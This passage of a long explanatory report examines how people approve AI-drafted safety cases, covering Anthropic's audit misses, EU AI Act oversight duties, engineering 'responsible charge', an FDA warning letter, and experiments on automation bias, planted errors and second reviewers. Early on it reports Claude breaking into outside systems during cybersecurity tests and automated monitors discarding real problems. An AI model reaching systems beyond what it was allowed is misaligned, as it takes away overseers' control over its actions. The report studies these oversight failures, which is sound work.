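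Anthropic may already have had the material for a rough version of this test. Its red-teamers had deliberately asked harmful questions, and the model flagged 378 of their transcripts. Neither account of the audit gives the number of red-team transcripts that deserved a flag, so the share the model caught can't be calculated from them. It would be about 95 percent if there were 400 such transcripts and less than 10 percent if there were 4,000.

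The company does run tests like this on its routine monitoring of how staff use AI. That system has two automated stages, after which people read about 50 flagged sessions a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also removed most of the real problems, and staff who read only the remaining sessions would not have known.

Another AI-run search missed one of the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that it used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it announced three incidents on 30 July. The agents had overlooked a whole set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

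The fourth incident was not among the 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for outside review therefore exposed the mistake before METR had read anything, because staff had to assemble the complete record.

Anthropic drew a similar lesson from the filter gap, writing that it pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This finding is more useful than the audit's reassuring result because it concerns problems that nobody has yet thought to look for.

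### Other developers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company. When Bowman and colleagues published the pilot report in October 2025, they knew of no complete report like it from another leading developer. The closest equivalent is Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme. The outside reviewers of that argument went further than METR in one respect, by writing counter-cases.

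The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of failures in its own safeguards. If so, these cases don't show whether executives at OpenAI or Google DeepMind check their safety reports more or less carefully than Anthropic's do. The missing survey answer, the filter gap and the fourth incident are public because Anthropic disclosed them or gave a reviewer enough access to find them, so a company that did neither would look more careful than it was.

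## What laws, standards and professional rules require of the person who signs

Anthropic wrote its own rules on who approves a risk report, and it can rewrite them. In many other fields, a government or a professional body decides what approvers must do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. This duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring or built into regulated products as safety components. *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers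 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so a mere countersignature from the second person is not enough. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

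None of these duties is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also softened companies' training duty from ensuring that their staff understand AI well enough to taking measures to support that understanding.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The German standards body DIN published the draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August, and public consultation closed on 7 October. Standards matter because the Act does not define effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could test for it. With a checklist, the auditor would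 confirm that the overseers have been warned about automation bias and that there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while the auditor recorded whether they caught its errors. The checklist is cheap but could pass a company whose overseers catch nothing. The empirical test measures whether oversight works, but it needs specialists and may not carry over to other settings. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

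In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn that providers may treat the awareness duty as a duty to display a notice. They note that the Act places this duty on the provider, although the deployer controls workload, deadlines and staffing, which also affect automation bias. They argue that courts should read the Act as requiring effective measures from both parties.

Even on that reading, Article 14 probably won't cover most tools that draft safety cases. Under the amended Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Tools meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency do not qualify. A vendor who sells a drafting tool as a way to save time could reasonably claim this exclusion, and would then not have to help the approver with automation bias.

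### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. A government can then adopt a faulty algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the person overseeing it. If something goes wrong, front-line staff take the blame instead of the vendor or the officials who chose the system.

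Green proposes giving institutions more responsibility for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work under four conditions: the overseer can change the outcome, knows enough about the system and the situation, has enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and intends to reduce the risk. They agree with Green in part, warning against writing "effective oversight" into law without a clear idea of what it means. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also treats oversight as a necessary safeguard, but criticises the assumptions about human judgement behind the AI Act.

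The four conditions help explain why a signature is weak evidence. It shows that the approver could have refused, but not that they understood the system, were alert enough to act on a doubt, or wanted to find a problem.

Safety cases still need a human approver despite Green's objection, because someone has to be answerable for running a reactor. But his demand for evidence is a good fit here too. A company could be required to show that people find planted errors before it lets them approve AI-written safety cases. Someone would need to read that evidence carefully, or it would become another document approved without scrutiny.

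### Responsible charge

Professional engineers in the United States work under an older and more demanding rule. Each state licenses engineers, and many plans need a licensed engineer's seal. The engineer who seals a plan must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directing it and not just signing the result. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control.

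In North Carolina, according to training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and authority to change or reject it throughout its development. The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions and must keep the calculations and other records. In a dispute, the engineer has to prove all this. When several professionals certify the same work, each must note under the seal which subject they are certifying. This rule would have helped with the Nimrod safety case, where each organisation assumed that another had done the checking.

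Someone who first sees a safety case when an AI tool has finished it has trouble meeting this standard, however carefully they read it, because they had no authority over the work while it was under way. An engineer who sets the tool's task, chooses its sources and revises its drafts has a better claim to meeting it, but the rule assumes that subordinates can explain their choices. A language model asked to explain a choice can produce a plausible reason that played no part in what it wrote.

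In an NSPE ethics case, Engineer A thoroughly checked a report that AI had written but reviewed AI-assisted design documents only "at a high level". The society's ethics board has long welcomed new technology, provided the engineering is done professionally. A high-level review would be hard to reconcile with North Carolina's requirement of full professional knowledge. Architects have a similar rule, called responsible control, and Building Enclosure reports that their national licensing council plans to reassess whether the rule adequately covers AI tools.

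The duty to answer questions is the most useful part of the rule for safety cases, because a regulator can test it. The regulator could ask the person who approved the hospital shuttle's safety case to explain, without the document at hand, what would happen if the battery failed. An approver who had only skimmed the draft would probably struggle, and one who had read it closely might then realise that it never mentions the battery.

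### The warning letter to Purolea

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied an existing rule on document approval to AI-written text. It did so in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records.

The FDA objected to Purolea's failure to check that its AI-generated documents were accurate and met manufacturing rules, not to its use of AI. That failure broke a regulation that makes a drug company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting the company's procedures and specifications. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any AI output or recommendation.

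The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the legally required evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives a good product. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The FDA's remedy might not have prevented this omission error, because a reviewer who doesn't know that process validation is compulsory can clear every AI-written page without noticing that it is missing. The FDA separately advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which would have been more likely to expose the gap.

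Manufacturing Chemist describes the FDA's letter to Purolea as believed to be the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a breach of manufacturing rules. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the agency's fourth warning letter to mention AI. These can both be right, since the earlier letters may have mentioned AI without citing its misuse as a breach. The letter is weak evidence of how well-run companies review AI drafts, because inspectors found insects and filth in Purolea's factory and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes. Purolea had stopped production by the time the FDA wrote.

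### Frontier AI

The laws on the most capable AI models require less of the individual approver than either of these older rules. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and how it uses outsiders to assess risks. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none could comply by disclosing that.

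SB 53 does not require a named executive to sign the assessment. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover an honest mistake such as Anthropic's miscounted survey answer. It is less clear whether publishing a risk report that no executive has read would be reasonable, and no court appears to have decided this.

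The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on outside checks. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to assign responsibility for serious risks within the company and to send a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The evaluators do not have to approve the company's argument about the model, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released.

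Company policies usually leave the decision with senior management. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Outside evaluation depends on whether it is feasible and whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. Anthropic's policy has a similar structure, and GovAI called its conditions for outside review a very high bar.

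### Qualifying the tool or the workflow

Engineers already have rules, known as tool qualification, for software that helps them build safety-critical products. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electronics in road vehicles, a company first asks whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or hide one. If so, it assesses how confident it is that the rest of its process would prevent or catch that error. If its confidence is high, it can use the tool without qualifying it. Otherwise it has to justify its trust in the tool, for example by testing it or examining how the vendor developed it.

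This makes sense for a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) whose output goes through thousands of automatic tests. But a company might claim high confidence in an AI drafting tool because an engineer reviews every draft, and it would then be using an untested human review to justify not testing the AI.

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique objects that tool qualification looks for wrong output. A plausible but incomplete hazard list does not count as a malfunction, yet it can stop the reviewer from thinking of what is missing. He makes the same criticism of a draft international specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, which has an annex on AI-based tools. He proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including who does what and in which order, because two hazard analyses can look identical when one reflects an engineer's own thinking and the other is an AI draft that the engineer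 only edited.

An assessor would ask three things:

- For each part of the analysis, did the person or the AI go first?
- If the AI went first, is there evidence that it is good enough for draft-first review to do no worse than a person working alone?
- Which claims came from the AI, and did anyone do more than edit them?

A company could start recording the answers to the first and third questions now. The second is much harder because it requires a score for the AI's ability to find hazards. Siddique also argues that nobody can benchmark safety competence reliably, since experts legitimately disagree and no one knows the full list of hazards before the system is in use. Until someone solves that problem, assessors can use workflow qualification to decide where to be suspicious, but not to judge whether a particular workflow is good enough. Workflow qualification also depends on honest records,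 since an engineer could read the AI's draft, write up much the same hazards and file the result as an independent analysis.

### Whether liability makes people check

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who approves or oversees | Competence required | Check by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | An overseer chosen by the deployer | Yes | Only for some biometric matches |
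| Responsible charge | A licensed engineer who directed the work | Yes | No |
| US drug manufacturing | The company's quality unit | Yes | Within the company |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the company | No | Disclosed but not required |
| EU code of practice | Left to the company, which must assign responsibility | Of outside evaluators | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions |

None of these laws, standards or professional rules sets a minimum time for reading a document or expressly requires measuring what share of errors approvers catch. They rely largely on the consequences for approvers who are caught signing without checking properly. Fear of a lawsuit or a lost licence might make approvers check more carefully, or only keep better records of their checks.

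The checking condition from the mathematical models can show how the second outcome arises. Suppose 5 percent of drafts have a serious flaw, and an approver would be liable for $1 million if one got through. The expected liability is $50,000 per draft. A real check costs $20,000 and catches half of the flaws, so the total expected cost falls to $45,000. Now suppose that $2,000 spent on checklists and meeting minutes would persuade a court to excuse nine-tenths of the liability. The total falls to $7,000, though nobody has checked the draft. The $20,000 check would then save only another $2,500 in liability, so a self-interested approver would skip it.

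These numbers are invented, but they show that liability encourages checking only if courts can tell a real check from one that was only documented. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this is difficult because a single decision seldom proves automation bias, and re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what overseers were told and at time stamps that suggest inattention. Like the logs from Utah's warrant system, time stamps can show that a reviewer approved a document too quickly to have read it carefully, but a longer review time doesn't prove that the reviewer did.

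Liability without fault avoids part of this problem. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product however carefully it documented its approvals. The company therefore has a reason to want flaws found. But the directive also encourages record-keeping. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Also, the company owes the compensation, so the approver feels pressure to find flaws only if the company passes that pressure on.

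Under responsible charge, the individual engineer can lose a licence. That gives an engineer in mid-career a strong motive to check carefully, but it doesn't help when an approver honestly believes the draft is complete, as Purolea's owner apparently did. Experiments on accountability have tested whether people check more when they expect to justify their decisions, but they did not test liability law. No study appears to have compared how many flaws approvers find under different legal rules, or before and after a rule changed. The AI Act's postponement gives researchers until December 2027 to measure how well overseers catch errors before Article 14 applies, which would let them compare error-catching before and after.

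## Tests of procedures that make a reviewer check

An organisation can change how its approvers review documents without waiting for a law. Researchers have tried some changes in short experiments, and a few industries have adopted others with little testing.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that stops people from accepting an answer automatically, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Human-first review is one of the more demanding kinds. For a safety case, the approver would read the design documents, list the hazards and the evidence they expect to see, and submit that list before receiving the AI's draft.

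Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, but misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion immediately. In one of the three forcing designs, they had to answer first and could then revise. In the others, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

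| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. Someone who approves reactors should probably accept that loss in exchange for the gain when the AI is wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't support preferring human-first review to a 30-second wait.

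Buçinca and her co-authors also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The average ratings support this only weakly. Participants' wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance, though they did find the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mainly on a correlation between liking or trusting a design more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation may exist because trusting people check less, whatever the design.

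Other trials have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, cited in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), found forcing strategies ineffective against biases in medical diagnosis. In Everett's trial, from *AI Consilium*, AI helped physicians whether they or the AI went first.

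Human-first review may also do little to help people notice that a tool has got worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which 48 physicians worked with an AI that became less reliable over time. Half saw the AI's recommendation first and half made their own diagnosis first. Only three physicians in each group reported noticing the decline unprompted. Those who diagnosed first became less confident in their own unaided diagnoses, although their accuracy did not fall. They may have blamed themselves when the AI disagreed with them.

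In the experiment closest to approving a document, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing, and then the draft (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*). Before seeing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, some answered both sets, and some answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental effort. Asking both sets may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. But participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so an organisation that chose its procedure by polling its reviewers could pick the wrong one.

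Asking approvers about assumptions suits safety cases well. An approver who has to write down what must be true for the shuttle's backup brake to work has a fair chance of writing that the brake must have power.

An approver can defeat all of these procedures by complying superficially. Someone who has to submit a hazard list before seeing the draft can write five obvious hazards in ten minutes, or ask a chatbot for a list. Human-first review also takes days for a real safety case, and in Siddique's competence shadow model it loses its advantage when the schedule is shortened. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, therefore proposes it only for findings where an undetected AI error would be serious enough to justify the extra time, but has not tested the proposal.

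### The rarity effect and planted errors

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without AI. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom find anything become more willing to conclude that nothing is there, and an approver whose drafts are nearly always sound is in the same position.

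Seeded errors, which an organisation plants on purpose, make flaws less rare. If one draft in 100 has a serious flaw and the organisation plants one in every tenth draft, the approver meets a flaw in about 11 percent of drafts. On Wolfe's figures, the miss rate would fall from 30 percent to around 16 percent. People reading safety cases are unlikely to match these figures exactly, because Wolfe's participants spent seconds on each picture. The benefit can continue after the planting stops. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more targets when these became rare again. Part of the improvement comes from people being more willing to object, so false alarms probably rise too.

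Airports use the same idea. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. This keeps screeners practised and gives managers a detection rate, but it does not guarantee that real threats get caught. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, years after planted images had come into use there. Some testers carried the items on their bodies, where the bag scanner could not show them, so the result is only weak evidence about planted images, though it does show why a good score on planted threats needs an outside check.

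Stein proposes giving nuclear reviewers periodic blind tests with inserted errors, and suggests that a falling detection rate could be an earlier sign of growing automation bias than ordinary performance figures. Stein also says that in aviation, training that exposes people to deliberate automation failures works better than only warning them that failures are possible.

### The flying squirrel in the police report

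Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft before swearing that it is true. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) says that departments can have the software insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, to catch officers who have not read the draft.

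Most departments seem not to have wanted it. Axon's chief executive said that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it", but he gave no numbers, and his remark dates from 2024 or earlier. Departments have dropped other safeguards. By default, the software excludes incidents involving felonies or arrests, but Axon executives said that agencies were rapidly removing these restrictions. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes documents, uncovered by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, showing that agencies turned off tools that indicate which reports AI wrote.

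Departments that did switch on the squirrel test would learn only whether officers had skimmed the text, because a sentence that absurd is much easier to find than a wrong street name or an invented threat. Draft One also inserts bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in, but EFF, an American digital-rights group, points out that officers can quickly delete them. Axon told one police department that, at least three times, a bug had let officers bypass the safeguard against submitting unread reports.

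A department also could not go back and count the errors its officers had corrected. EFF found that Draft One did not save its original draft, and an Axon manager said this was deliberate, to avoid "disclosure headaches". California has since passed a law that requires police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. A company that uses AI to draft safety cases should also keep every draft, because comparing the AI's version with the approved one takes little effort and shows what the reviewers changed.

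### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors also allow an estimate of how many real ones the reviewer missed. Suppose an organisation plants 10 errors in a draft, and the approver finds 6 of them along with 9 real errors. If the approver finds real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the 9 are six-tenths of the real total:

real errors = 9 × 10 / 6 = 15

Six real errors therefore remain in the document.

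That estimate is rough, because a reviewer who finds 6 of 10 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The draft could then still contain anywhere from 1 to 25 real errors.

The assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to find matters even more. If the approver finds real errors only half as often as planted ones, the 9 real errors found are three-tenths of a total of 30, and 21 remain. Planted errors are probably easier to find, since somebody had to think of them. An engineer who doesn't know that the shuttle's brake and computer share a battery cannot plant that flaw. But the engineer can delete a known hazard from the draft and see whether the approver notices. The organisation should count planted omissions separately from planted false statements, because an approver may be good at finding one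 kind and poor at finding the other.

A planted error that reaches the final document could cause the accident that the review is meant to prevent. The safest method is never to put one in the final document's file:

1. A custodian who is neither the author nor the approver locks a clean master copy and plants the errors in a duplicate, keeping a list of them.
2. The approver reviews the duplicate, which carries a mark on every page so that nobody can mistake it for the real document.
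3. The custodian reveals the list, and the author makes the real corrections in the master.
4. Software compares the master with the duplicate. They should differ only in the planted errors and the corrections.
5. The approver reads the passages that differ and signs the master.

An approver could defeat the test by comparing the document with an earlier draft or by learning the custodian's habits. Approvers who know there are always ten planted errors may stop looking after the tenth, so the number should vary and approvers should not know it in advance.

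### Being answerable for accuracy

Before testing whether accountability helps, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured how often people rely on an imperfect aid. In the experiment, reported in *Automation*, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted the instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the instruments were always right. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, believing on average that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Telling approvers that an AI tool is unreliable may therefore not be enough to make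 them check it.

In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told students they would be accountable for particular parts of their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for something else, such as response speed, did not have the same effect. The experiment did not make students accountable for following a procedure, so it did not test Stein's interpretation, which may be right, that complying with a procedure protects less than feeling personally accountable. The results do suggest that holding approvers to a deadline will get approvals done on time without necessarily making them careful.

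The effect was weaker in professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but the experimenters had not caused that feeling, and careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little, and the same could be true of licensed engineers.

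Smaller experiments on accountability had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, unless they were held accountable. But in an experiment on choosing job applicants, people checked more thoroughly after reading about the system's errors, and not after reading about their own responsibility. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI, and those who expected to justify their strategy took longer.

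Approvers can satisfy a demand for accountability by keeping good records, as they can with legal liability. This is harder if the organisation judges them on the errors they miss. To do that, it must plant errors or audit the approved documents.

### Time, volume, written reasons and audits

Organisations could also set a minimum review time. The closest test of this is the 30-second wait in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which helped about as much as the other two forcing designs. Someone looking at a picture of a meal for 30 seconds has little to do but think about it, whereas an approver with a two-week minimum can open the file and then do other work for nine days before reading it. A minimum time is more useful as a promise from management that nobody will press the approver to sign sooner.

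US rules bar technicians who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer from looking at more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The rule followed reports that some laboratories had rushed the work and missed cancers. It is a precedent for limiting how many safety cases one person may review, but it isn't experimental evidence, and nobody knows what the right limit would be. An approver could also evade such a limit by having a subordinate read the documents and then signing them all.

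Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) tested written reasons more directly by making people justify some of their judgements, chosen at random. In two experiments, this changed neither the accuracy of the judgements nor how people reached them. It only made people less confident when they had to justify themselves. Approvers can now also have a language model write their reasons. Specific questions, like those about assumptions that Ghosh and colleagues used, seem more promising than a blank "justification" box, and approvers who have to answer them aloud can't have a model answer for them.

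In a deep audit, someone repeats an approver's review from scratch, ideally without seeing what the approver found. The same US rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10 percent of the cervical smears that technicians judged normal. Stein recommends periodic audits of the whole review process, including checks on whether reviewers' recorded disagreements with the AI have any substance.

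The best experiment on audits is Benjamin Olken's study of corruption in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4 percent. The certain audits cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. People who approve safety cases might respond less than those officials did, because an official who steals money knows what an audit could reveal, while an approver who missed a flaw does not. The threat of an audit should make approvers open the test log, but it cannot make them think of a flaw that hasn't occurred to them.

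### A plan for one 200-page safety case

Suppose an approver receives a 200-page AI-drafted safety case for the hospital shuttle. The plan below assumes that:

- the draft contains 2,000 checkable statements, and 60 of them would change the decision if they were false;
- the approver knows this kind of vehicle and has no other work during the review;
- each statement links to the exact page of its source, so that an important one takes 20 minutes to check and an ordinary one takes 10;
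- the approver reads ten pages an hour;
- a colleague acts as custodian and plants ten errors, of which four are omissions.

The links matter because, in five studies that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. The hours are estimates, and no one has tested the plan as a whole.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the design documents, talk to drivers and mechanics, and write a hazard list before seeing the draft | 16 |
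| Read the whole draft, noting what each main claim assumes | 20 |
| Check the 60 decisive statements against their sources | 20 |
| Check 60 of the other statements, chosen at random | 10 |
| Compare the hazard list with the draft and follow up the gaps | 8 |
| Go through the planted errors and re-examine the parts where the approver missed some | 6 |
| Write the reasons for the decision and answer questions about it | 4 |
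| **Approver's total** | **84** |
| Custodian's work | 12 |
| Deep audit of one approval in ten, at 80 hours each, averaged over all approvals | 8 |
| **Total** | **104** |

The approver needs just over two working weeks to review the case. If AI drafting saved about four weeks, the low end of the estimate for Everstar's tool, the company would still save nearly half of that time. A case written by people would also need a review.

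Reading speed is the weakest assumption. Tom Gilb, who wrote a standard textbook on inspecting software documents, recommended checking about one page an hour. At that rate, the reading alone would take 200 hours. The plan instead concentrates the close checking on 120 statements, the 60 that matter most and 60 chosen at random. If all 60 random ones are correct, the approver can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the others are wrong. Nearly 100 statements could still be false, though none of them should be among the 60 that matter most.

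The company should set the passing score in advance. Suppose it requires the approver to find at least 8 of the 10 planted errors. An approver who finds 90 percent of such errors on average passes 93 percent of the time, but one who finds only 60 percent still passes about one time in six. If the company instead combines the results of five safety cases and requires 40 of the 50 planted errors, the weaker approver's chance of passing falls to well under 1 percent. A company should therefore judge its approvers on several safety cases, and treat a low score on one of them as a reason to repeat that review.

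If the company can spare only about half of the approver's time, I would not shorten every step equally.

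## Tests of second reviewers, AI critics and arguments built to be checked

An organisation that doubts whether one approver checks well enough can add a second reviewer, human or AI. It can also require the author to set out the argument in a form that makes flaws easier to find.

### What a second reviewer adds in theory

A reviewer who finds a share d of all flaws misses a given flaw with probability 1 − d. Two independent reviewers both miss it with probability (1 − d)². If d is 0.7, one reviewer misses 30 percent of flaws and the pair misses 9 percent.

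Keeping the reviewers apart is not enough to make them independent. Suppose each reviewer finds 95 percent of the easier half of the flaws and 45 percent of the harder half. Each still finds 70 percent overall, but two reviewers who never speak to each other now both miss about 15 percent, because the same flaws are hard for both. In general, the chance that both miss a flaw is (1 − d)² + v, where d is the average detection rate and v is the variance of the detection rate across flaws, here 0.25², or 0.0625.

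A second reviewer also adds false alarms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound documents, and the organisation holds back any document that either one rejects. If 50 of 1,000 documents are flawed, a fully independent second reviewer stops about 10 more of the flawed ones and 45 more of the sound ones. The extra false alarms can be worth accepting for a reactor, especially if the author can answer an objection in a day.

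### Experiments with pairs of people

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for a rare letter E, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. In the first experiment, neither partner saw the other's marks. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets and pairs found 71 percent. Two independent people at the solo rate would have found about 64 percent, so the pairs got the full theoretical gain. Pairs also averaged 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

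In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that were presented as the first inspector's but were scripted to make that inspector look highly reliable. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching, though pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also describes an earlier experiment on checking documents, which is closer to reviewing a safety case. The second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. An approver who receives a report from a respected assessor may likewise check less carefully.

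In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied routine breast screening of 1.1 million English women whose mammograms were each read by two people. Some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. Among women at their first screening, second readers agreed with a decision to recall 75 percent of the time if they could see it and 70 percent if they could not. Seeing a decision to clear a woman had no visible effect, as second readers recalled about 2.3 percent of these women either way.

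In England, where other readers settle disagreements, hiding the first reader's decision from the second made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which no other reader settled disagreements. Pairs in that study found 83 percent of cancers when the second reader could not see the first decision and 76 percent when they could. In another Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a second reader raised the cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings and the recalls from 30 to 36. About one in eight of the additional recalls found a cancer, compared with one in five of the original ones.

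Pairs have done much worse at catching automation failures. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a flight simulation and an imperfect aid like those in Skitka's experiment on individual students. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss the events and to follow the wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Cymek cites two other aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals. In a simulated chemical plant, people cross-checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one experiment the pair together checked no more than one person alone.

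In the first experiment, Cymek's partners each searched the images for themselves, whereas both members of a cockpit crew could rely on the same aid. Two approvers who read the same AI draft are more like the crew. The second approver would probably add more by doing a human-first review without seeing the first approver's comments.

### AI as the second reviewer

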